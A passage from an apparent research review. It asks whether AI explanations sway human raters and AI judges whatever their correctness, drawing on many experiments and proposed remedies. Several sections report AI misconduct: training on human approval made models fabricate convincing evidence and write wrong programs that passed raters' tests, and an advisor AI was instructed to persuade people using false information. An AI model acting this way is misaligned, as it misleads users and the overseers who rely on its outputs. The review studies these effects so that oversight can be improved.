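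Everyone in this experiment had already committed to a guess. People generally give advice little weight once they have done so, which left explanations little room to affect acceptance. Most people who commented on the bogus explanations also found them at least somewhat plausible. Some of these explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly seen only the lyrics, title, singer and country, and nobody remarked on this.

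People are probably easier to sway when they can't judge the answer for themselves. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose results were hard to assess. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported more trust than those who saw only predictions, and changed their own predictions to match the system's significantly more often.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,192 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise the rating. Some people saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the verdicts were wrong.

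A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the explanations made it considerably larger.

Danry and colleagues cite the copying-machine study as evidence that an explanation's mere presence can change beliefs. They didn't test this with empty explanations, but they did classify their explanations by logical validity. Invalid explanations were less persuasive than valid ones for false headlines (p = .02), but the difference was not significant for true headlines (p = .13).

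If explanations persuaded only by being there, their validity should make no difference, so this is weak evidence that their content influences people. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to believe. The analysis also treated the ratings as independent, although each person gave 20 of them, which tends to make p-values too small.

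### AI models as judges

The most detailed comparisons use AI models as judges, and models may respond to text for different reasons than people do. But developers also use models to rate answers, so it matters what sways them.

Cai and colleagues' experiment has the widest range of explanations. In one example, the question was which country had the second-lowest GDP per person at the end of a chart, and the proposed answer was Ethiopia. A plain justification described the lines at the chart's right-hand edge. In the empty version, "several key visual elements stand out that are directly relevant to the question", but none is named. The mismatched version was about the burden of disease in Tajikistan, a topic from a different chart. The figures below are averages over the 14 judges.

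| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

The presence of an explanation made the judges reject wrong answers 3.1 points more often, but the content of a plain justification made them do so 15.8 points less often, for a total fall of 12.7 points. Without the empty group, researchers would have found the same total and might have attributed it to presence.

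None of the explanations clearly changed how well judges, on average, could tell right answers from wrong ones. Even the mismatched explanations didn't, though they made judges much more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. So a change in the acceptance threshold doesn't show that judges ignored what an explanation says. They can respond strongly to its content without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

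Relevance to the answer seems to matter more than rhetoric. Cai and colleagues wrote persuasive explanations using 41 techniques, including threats, flattery and appeals to experts. Explanations with more rhetoric did not lower rejection more (the rank correlation was zero), and on average persuasion did no better than plain justification. Persuasive explanations also swayed the judges on a set of easy questions, where the judges' own answers were 93% correct, cutting rejection of wrong answers from 84% to about 77%.

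The empty text was an imperfect control, though. It ended by claiming only "moderate confidence", which may have made the judges more cautious, and it was harder to read than the other explanations. More fluent and confident filler might have raised acceptance. Poor readability can't explain the effect of the mismatched text, which was about as easy to read as the plausible explanations. Results also varied between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, became slightly stricter by the same amount whether an explanation was plausible or empty.

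*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. Two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judged forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They saw each forecast with the data behind it, estimated its error by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In some cases they also saw an explanation of the forecast, and in others they saw an explanation of a different week's forecast.

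| | No explanation | Real | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct range | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect on accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. But the increase from swapped explanations was just short of significance (p = .051), and all the differences are small. In another of their experiments, with the same task and data, real explanations did not significantly raise confidence (p = .62).

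The two papers also differ in their unrelated explanations and in what judges had to do. An explanation of another week's electricity use mentions the same household and the same kinds of data, so it may still look relevant. An explanation about Tajikistan is obviously unrelated to Ethiopia's GDP. Lukassen and colleagues' judges rated confidence in their own estimates, whereas Cai and colleagues' judges decided whether to accept someone else's answer.

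Lukassen and colleagues did test acceptance in a further experiment, though without swapped explanations. They corrupted some of the data, which made some forecasts unreliable, and asked the judges which forecasts to trust. With explanations, the judges detected 15% of the unreliable forecasts, down from 30% without them, and accepted 98.3% of the sound ones, up from 95%. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell sound forecasts from unreliable ones hardly changed (d' went from 1.12 to 1.08), but their threshold for accepting a forecast fell (*c* went from −1.08 to −1.58). The explanations made the judges more lenient towards every forecast, much as plausible explanations did in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

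### Does it depend on what researchers measure?

These results might be consistent if satisfaction and confidence depend on whether there is an explanation, while acceptance depends on whether the explanation supports the answer. The table covers the experiments that used empty or unrelated explanations.

| Experiment | Outcome | Empty or unrelated, compared with none | Real, compared with empty or unrelated |
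|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues, people | Stated trust | Higher | About the same |
| Eiband and colleagues, people | Chose the recommended meal | Higher, not significant | The same |
| Shymanski and colleagues, people, chess | Satisfaction | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Shymanski and colleagues, people, pensions | Satisfaction | No clear difference | About the same for the AI, unclear for the practice |
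| Lukassen and colleagues, AI judges | Confidence | Slightly higher, not quite significant | No clear difference |
| Cai and colleagues, AI judges | Acceptance | Slightly lower if empty, much lower if mismatched | Higher |

The claim about satisfaction combines two ideas, that an explanation's content matters little and that having an explanation makes people more satisfied. People can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one and still be no more satisfied than people who got no explanation. The pension experiment is fairly good evidence that satisfaction with the AI doesn't depend much on content. The evidence that having an explanation raises satisfaction is much weaker, and comes mainly from a study by Eiband and colleagues in which 30 people rated trust. The only evidence about confidence comes from two AI models.

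A strong result supports the claim about acceptance, but it again comes from AI models. Danry and colleagues' finding on invalid explanations suggests the same is true of people. The salad findings suggest the opposite, unless the promise of the best result explains them. *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Freel and colleagues, 2024) is a clearer counterexample. According to Shymanski and colleagues, it found that empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier, compared with no explanation. According to its subtitle, detailed explanations can *reduce* agreement. Folkes's copier experiments suggest this may be because a more detailed explanation gives people more to object to.

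Who seems to be explaining may matter too. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. In a study by Lee and colleagues, empty explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but had no such effect for AI moderators. A person who gives even a poor reason shows some consideration for the listener, and people may not credit a machine with the same consideration. If so, the copier effect would apply only weakly to raters who know that a model wrote the answer.

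It makes sense to keep the outcomes separate because what people say about an AI only partly predicts what they do with its advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it, but trust accounted for only 18% of the variation. In Palod and colleagues' study of false trust, people's opinions of the reasoning traces also didn't match their acceptance of the answers. So a developer who knows that users like a model's explanations still doesn't know whether those explanations will lead raters to accept wrong answers.

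### How many people would it take?

The human experiments are too small to settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with the usual two-sided test, an experimenter needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each group. With 63 per group, the pension experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.5. The chess survey needed a difference of about 0.7, and Eiband and colleagues' groups of ten needed about 1.25. Irrelevant neuroscience, for comparison, raises satisfaction with explanations by about 0.25. To detect a presence effect of that size, an experimenter would need about 250 people per group, or 750 for all three.

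Newer studies have measured whether people accept AI advice, but most compare explanations with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without (69.9%), but overrode wrong advice about as often either way (37.7% with, 40.0% without). According to the paper, these results should not be taken as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The overall effect on acceptance was modest, and it could have come from the presence of an explanation, its content or both.

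In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations changed neither how often people accepted the AI's advice nor how confident they were in their decisions. The trust questionnaire showed no significant rise either. The paper compares this with the effect of placebic explanations, because people welcomed the explanations and looked at them without acting differently. But a placebic effect would have raised trust or acceptance, so the results are better evidence that the presence of explanations did little.

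*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the content of explanations made a large difference. On questions from the American law school admission test, people were right 72.5% of the time with explanations from a language model, 55.5% with explanations from experts and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. People saw an explanation in both of the first two cases, so the presence of an explanation can't account for the 17-point gap between them. The model's explanations also helped people reject its wrong answers, though people still failed to correct more than half of these. The explanations may have helped here because legal reasoning puzzles contain everything needed to check an argument.

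Cai and colleagues' experiment still needs to be run with several hundred human raters in place of the models. The empty explanations would have to match the real ones in length and readability, without the diet app's promise or the chart example's hedge. If raters still approved answers more often with these explanations than with none, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation.

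## What happens when people judge wrong AI answers that come with reasoning?

Several experiments come closer to a rater's job by asking people to judge AI answers that they can't easily check. Most have no group that saw empty explanations, but they include both right and wrong answers, so they can test whether people can tell them apart.

### Answers beyond the reader's knowledge

Palod and colleagues used physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates online, expecting them to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

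One group of about 25 people saw only the answers. Four more groups of that size also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against it. The main measure was *false trust*, the share of answers judged correct that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

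| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The last column is calculated from the two acceptance rates using the signal detection formula. False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If 90% of the answers had been right, false trust in the trace group would have been only about 7% at the same acceptance rates.

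Palod and colleagues' figures don't fit well with their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but didn't change acceptance of wrong answers. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

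By *d'*, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, the traces helped about as much as the two-sided arguments. The two groups were also equally accurate (60.4%), though the people who saw traces were more lenient. The researchers nevertheless describe the two-sided arguments as the only explanations that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

These results are uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, which gives the difference between two rates a standard error of about 7 points. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by about twice that, but none of the differences for wrong answers is clearly more than chance. The results weakly suggest that people got some real information from the reasoning, since a habit of approving any answer that comes with reasons should have raised acceptance of wrong answers too.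 However, a sample this small could have missed a modest effect on wrong answers.

People accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that 45% of the answers with traces they found helpful were wrong, compared with 56% of the others, so perceived helpfulness was only a weak sign that an answer was correct. Relying on it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the bonus depended on a yes-or-no verdict, and even a weak sign is worth following in that case. People also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have rated a trace more highly because they had already accepted its conclusion.

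These participants had an incentive to be right, as some paid raters do. But they had no training as raters, and the study was deliberately designed so that they couldn't verify the answers.

### Length and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people's confidence in a language model's answer predicts whether it is right. In the first round, 122 people read models' answers to exam or trivia questions, along with the models' ordinary explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

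They measured discrimination with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence ratings.

| Model | AUC, model | AUC, people | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people |
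|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 10 points | 26 points |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15 points | 29 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 14 points | 17 points |

If confidence follows a normal curve, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a *d'* of about 0.3, and 0.75 to nearly 1. The explanations gave readers very little of the information the models had about which answers were likely to be wrong.

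In a second round with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind only stated how sure the model was, without giving reasons. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there were no reasons. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favored no difference between the two by about four to one.

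Steyvers and colleagues infer that people were reading shallowly and using length as a cue. This fits the earlier finding that people with little at stake respond to the number of arguments. But the long explanations also said more, so people may have been responding to the added content. For example, a longer explanation of why two colliding carts end up with the same velocity might add the law of conservation of momentum. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to pad an explanation without adding reasons.

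People used information about the model's confidence when explanations included it. They were much less confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which this wording matched the model's own confidence, people's AUC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. People had therefore discriminated poorly partly because the ordinary explanations left out how confident the model was.

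The participants were American online workers paid a flat fee of $5 or $8, and most had no expertise in the subjects. When they chose their own answers to the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. Trained raters might rely less on length, but only if they had something better to judge by.

### When the evidence is available

Explanations should do less harm when people can check them against something. People can check answers to law school admission questions, for instance, using only the text on the page. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a language model's explanations for these questions raised agreement with right AI answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and raised the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one from 27.5% to 47.5%.

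A separate study with visual puzzles gave a different result. In it, 27 people chose the missing panel in a pattern, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Perhaps people find it harder to check words or a heatmap against a pattern than to check one verbal argument against another. But the two studies used different models to produce the explanations, so the puzzles may not be the cause of the difference.

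People who have the evidence may still not use it well. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants' suitability from 0 to 100%. Everyone saw each applicant's CV and a score from a supposed AI system. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the people also saw bar charts showing how qualities such as grades and English skills had affected each score.

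When the scores were bad, people who saw the charts kept their own ratings closer to those scores than people who did not. The correlations in the paper imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected the charts to expose the bad scores. One chart, for instance, counted an applicant's final grade heavily against them, although the CV showed that it was above average. But the charts did not make the bad scores seem more unexpected. When the scores were accurate, the charts had no clear effect.

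People who saw charts also felt that they understood the system better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5), though they did not say they trusted it more. This fits the idea that feeling they understand a system makes people less likely to check it. But the charts could have caused both effects separately.

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere availability of an explanation persuaded people, but their experiment can't show this because the charts also gave specific, though false, reasons for a low rating. The result for bad scores also came from an exploratory analysis. Part of the effect came from the score itself, since people tend to stay near a number they have just seen, a tendency called *anchoring*. About 40% of the participants had experience selecting applicants, so many knew the task better than an ordinary online worker would, but they weren't under the time pressure that raters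 face.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarizes the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, in which people were no more likely to rely too much on the AI when it gave explanations than when it gave none. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations.

### How training selects what persuades

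In these experiments, the explanations stayed the same whatever people thought of them. Training on human approval changes the explanations as well. Wen and colleagues distinguish three standards that an answer might meet. It can be correct, a hurried person can approve it, or a reward model can predict that a person would approve it. Developers want the first, but training optimizes the third:

1. The language model writes many arguments, which differ partly by chance. Some contain statistics, and some contradict themselves.
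2. The reward model gives higher scores to arguments that resemble those people have approved.
3. Training makes high-scoring arguments more likely, along with whatever features they share.
4. The model writes new arguments, which vary around the new average, and the process repeats.

The formula for RLHF given earlier shows how fast a feature spreads. If *f* is the amount of some feature in an answer, such as its number of quotations, then

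d(average of *f*)/dβ = Cov(*f*, *r*)

The covariance on the right is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to get higher rewards. Correctness is one such feature, so training increases it only to the extent that correct answers get higher rewards. If raters notice contradictions but not false quotations, training will remove the contradictions and keep the false quotations, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

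Wen and colleagues saw something similar. Before training, their model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their causal fallacies were harder to spot. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but raters found what it made up after training more convincing.

The researchers trained models on two tasks, using two reward models for the questions about long passages. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases.

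| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

These figures also show what happened to right answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *H* the share of right answers that raters approve and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

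approval = pH + (1 − p)F

error = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

approval − error = 2pH − p

If the share of right answers (*p*) stays the same, approval of right answers rises only when overall approval rises by more than the raters' error rate. In programming, the two rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so the extra approval went entirely to wrong programs. With the reward model built for the question task, errors rose much more than approval, so raters approved fewer right answers than before. If raters had only lowered their threshold for acceptance, they would have approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so training the model had made them worse at telling the two apart.

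Laziness doesn't explain this. Raters used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The raters in the programming study saw only code, with no argument for it. The result is therefore weak evidence about why people believe explanations, though it is often quoted as evidence that AI models learn to argue persuasively. Raters mostly checked the code by running a few simple tests, and the training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the raters tried. They were also harder to read, so raters had to depend more on testing. The study shows how training can hide errors from a particular method of checking.

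Wen and colleagues used the raters most like professional ones. They hired 35 people through a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They also hired 10 students who were experienced programmers. The raters trained on practice examples, worked under time limits and earned more for correct verdicts, which paid $3 on the questions, compared with $1.50 for wrong ones.

The training was much less realistic. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reviewed the paper's code for ICLR Blogposts and found that the reward model never received the passages, so the covariance between correctness and reward was close to zero. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to give one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

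The criticism therefore supports the account of how selection works, but casts doubt on how strongly normal training selects for misleading arguments. Wen and colleagues' own check also supports that account, since models trained on actual correctness misled people far less. The programming result is less settled because the training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The reviewers did not repeat that experiment with these flaws fixed.

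### Advisors who are always wrong

If training makes wrong answers more convincing, people might still learn to distrust a model that keeps misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. The advisor was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and always disagreed with the person's original answer on the fifth. Some people were told the correct answer after every conversation.

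The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

| Advisor and question | Always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, person unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI, person unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| AI, person confident and right, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| AI, person confident and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
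| AI, person confident, with feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Human, person confident, with feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two rows need careful reading because people who are unsure often switch answers anyway. The researchers estimated that about 40% would switch by chance in the first experiment. In the third and fourth rows, the chance rate was about 3%, because people had been 95% confident on average in a correct answer.

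People learned to discount a bad advisor when they got feedback, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. This supports the view that people judge a source sensibly when they know its record, but can't reliably work out that record from the quality of the arguments.

A good track record helped the AI but did almost nothing for human advisors, who were other participants. The AI's advantage may come more from trust people started with than from trust it earned. On the first question of the last experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for humans. Its messages were about four times as long. Even when arguing for the truth, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as the claim that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity", compared with 5% for the AI. The two kinds of advisor differed in message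 length, fluency, knowledge and accuracy, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

Human advisors were clearly more persuasive when they argued for a right answer, winning people over 65% of the time, compared with 33% for a wrong one. The AI won people over 78% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 63% for a wrong one, a difference that just missed significance (p = .06). The experiment couldn't show that being right helped humans more than it helped the AI. Across all four experiments, the AI was about 1 percentage point more persuasive when arguing for a right answer if people were 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points more persuasive if they were 90% confident. Most of that larger gap came from people who were confident and right, and so were harder to persuade to change their answer. An argument's faults seem to matter mainly to readers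 who already know enough to notice them.

In the third experiment, the advisor's last answer was always wrong. A message that only stated that this answer was correct persuaded 17% of the people who got it, while a conversation persuaded 42%. This is much stronger evidence than Palod and colleagues' that reasoning can get people to accept wrong answers. However, the AI can also answer objections and flatter people in a conversation, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Flattery was associated with success, though it was not randomly assigned, and a conversation without any arguments might also have had some effect.

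Most of the participants in these experiments were psychology students earning course credit, and the last group were online workers. Unlike most raters, they had committed to an answer before hearing the AI's, which should have made them harder to sway. The AI also had instructions to persuade them, using false information if necessary. Raters who never learn which answers were right are like the participants who received no feedback. In the second experiment, those participants rated the advisor that had always been wrong as less accurate than the one that had always been right, but they followed both equally often.

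## What do attempts to make people less easily persuaded reveal about the cause?

Some of Jones and colleagues' participants learned from feedback to resist a bad advisor, but only someone who knows the right answers can give that feedback. Researchers have also tried remedies that don't require knowing the answers. Each is based on an assumption about why people accept bad explanations, so its results are evidence about the cause. If people think too little, more effort should help. If they see only one side, considering a rival answer should help. If they can't check an explanation, access to the evidence should help.

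A remedy can make up for a problem without removing it, so its success is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. A brighter lamp, for example, helps people read small print even when the trouble is their eyesight. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one cause than under the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that slowing raters down has an 80% chance of reducing wrong approvals if the cause is haste, and a 40% chance if it is one-sidedness, because some raters would use the time to think about the other answer. A reduction would then favor haste by only 2 to 1, while no reduction would favor one-sidedness by 3 to 1 (60% against 20%), as long as the raters really did slow down.

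A remedy can also seem to work by making people suspicious of everything, which raises their acceptance threshold without improving discrimination.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases come from a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments, with 150 people in total, on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They got some people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected people's judgments more than the instruction to be fair did.

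Telling people to be fair had less effect than telling them to consider the opposite. If people had only wanted to please the researchers, the instruction to be fair should have worked better, because it makes the researchers' aim obvious. The result suggests that people were willing to be fair but hadn't thought of the other side, which fits coherence-based reasoning better than laziness. But people told to consider the opposite were also told what to do, and the instruction may have worked by getting them to think more. A stricter test would compare them with a group that spent just as long finding more reasons for their own view.

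Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that listing arguments against an anchor reduced its influence, even on experts. In their second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, so the counterarguments apparently offset the anchor's effect without weakening the effect itself.

Having to argue against every answer they saw might also lead people to reject right answers, because anyone who looks for objections to a right answer can usually find a few. None of this evidence shows how many they would reject. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw arguments for and against each answer were less likely to accept right answers, as well as wrong ones, than people who saw only arguments in favor, though the groups were small.

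The problem may also be less common than the remedy implies. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that people seldom become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, although many writers cite a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper as showing that such evidence drives people further apart.

### Having to justify a judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone. In his early experiments, accountability made people less overconfident and less attached to first impressions. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger then tested when it helps.

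In one study, 325 people gave their opinions on four issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some expected to remain anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions to a liberal participant, a conservative one, or one they knew nothing about. People wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating a position, and coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, while acknowledging that some crimes seem to deserve it but that courts make mistakes scored 3.

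| Expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The benefit of accountability depends on what people think about as well as how much they think. If it only made people try harder, it should have raised the scores in both columns, but people who had already taken a position used their effort to defend it. Those who hadn't, and who couldn't guess what the listener wanted to hear, seem to have anticipated objections. Tetlock and colleagues also cite evidence that making a judgment more important increased overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it.

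People who knew the listener's views and had not yet taken a position moved towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher is more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 when anonymous.

Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Workplaces often fail to meet these conditions. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that employees usually know which procedures their evaluators approve of, so they may follow accepted practice even when it is bad. A rater who believes that supervisors like answers with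 citations could become more inclined to approve answers whose citations are fabricated.

Accountability also takes time. Tetlock and colleagues gave people five minutes to write their thoughts and told them to expect a recorded discussion. The four issues had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether more complex thoughts were more accurate, or whether they would lead people to reject sound answers.

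### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this kind of remedy to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three quarters of the time and explained its suggested replacements by their flavor and carbohydrate content. Some people saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, meant to make them think before relying on the AI. One design had them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked.

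| Identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI's suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who chose the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%, but it didn't raise overall accuracy. This may be because people also seem to have rejected about 5 percentage points more of the right suggestions (the calculated row). On these figures, people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (*d'* rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and harder to convince (*c* rose from −0.5 to −0.2). But the figures are reconstructed, and the study is too small to establish either change. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

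Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their results don't show that committing to an answer matters more than pausing. They do suggest that laziness is an incomplete explanation. When a wrong suggestion appeared immediately, people who enjoy effortful thinking followed it more often (77%) than people who don't (50%). The latter made more mistakes of their own. Forcing raised correct identifications by similar amounts in both groups. It helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more only on the harder measure, which also required choosing the best replacement.

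Later evidence on having people answer before they see the AI's advice is mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls the effect unclear but cites a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which answering first improved performance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five physicians made a diagnosis before consulting an AI and six used the AI throughout. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both groups, but the physicians who diagnosed first agreed with the AI more in the end. Eleven physicians are too few to settle much, but answering first evidently doesn't guarantee independent judgment.

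Answering first gives people an opinion to compare with the AI's, which they need for epistemic vigilance to work. But the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* suggest that it also makes them resist good advice. When the AI disagreed with people's own answers, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted right advice only 34% of the time. This corresponds to a *d'* of about 0.4 with a strict threshold (*c* = 0.6), which means they resisted wrong advice mainly because they were reluctant to change their answers at all.

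The same researchers used the data to simulate an alternative in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a *d'* of about 0.5. Tie-breakers were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they sided with the AI much more often. Because the AI was usually right in these disagreements, accuracy rose by about 4.5 points over ordinary AI advice. The method required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and increased acceptance of wrong answers.

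### Paying people to be right

Financial incentives test motivation more directly. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, changing the incentives significantly reduced reliance on wrong AI advice and improved overall performance. This suggests that some people could have done better but had too little reason to try.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Access to AI advice, most of it wrong, nearly stopped them from declining. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers. Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less, decline somewhat more often and answer more accurately.

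The paper concludes that AI changes people's willingness, not their capacity, to use their own judgment. The results only partly support this. In all three studies that varied the stakes, payment did not significantly change the AI's effect on how often people declined. Payment seems to have made people more careful in general but left most of the AI's influence in place.

### Putting the evidence within reach

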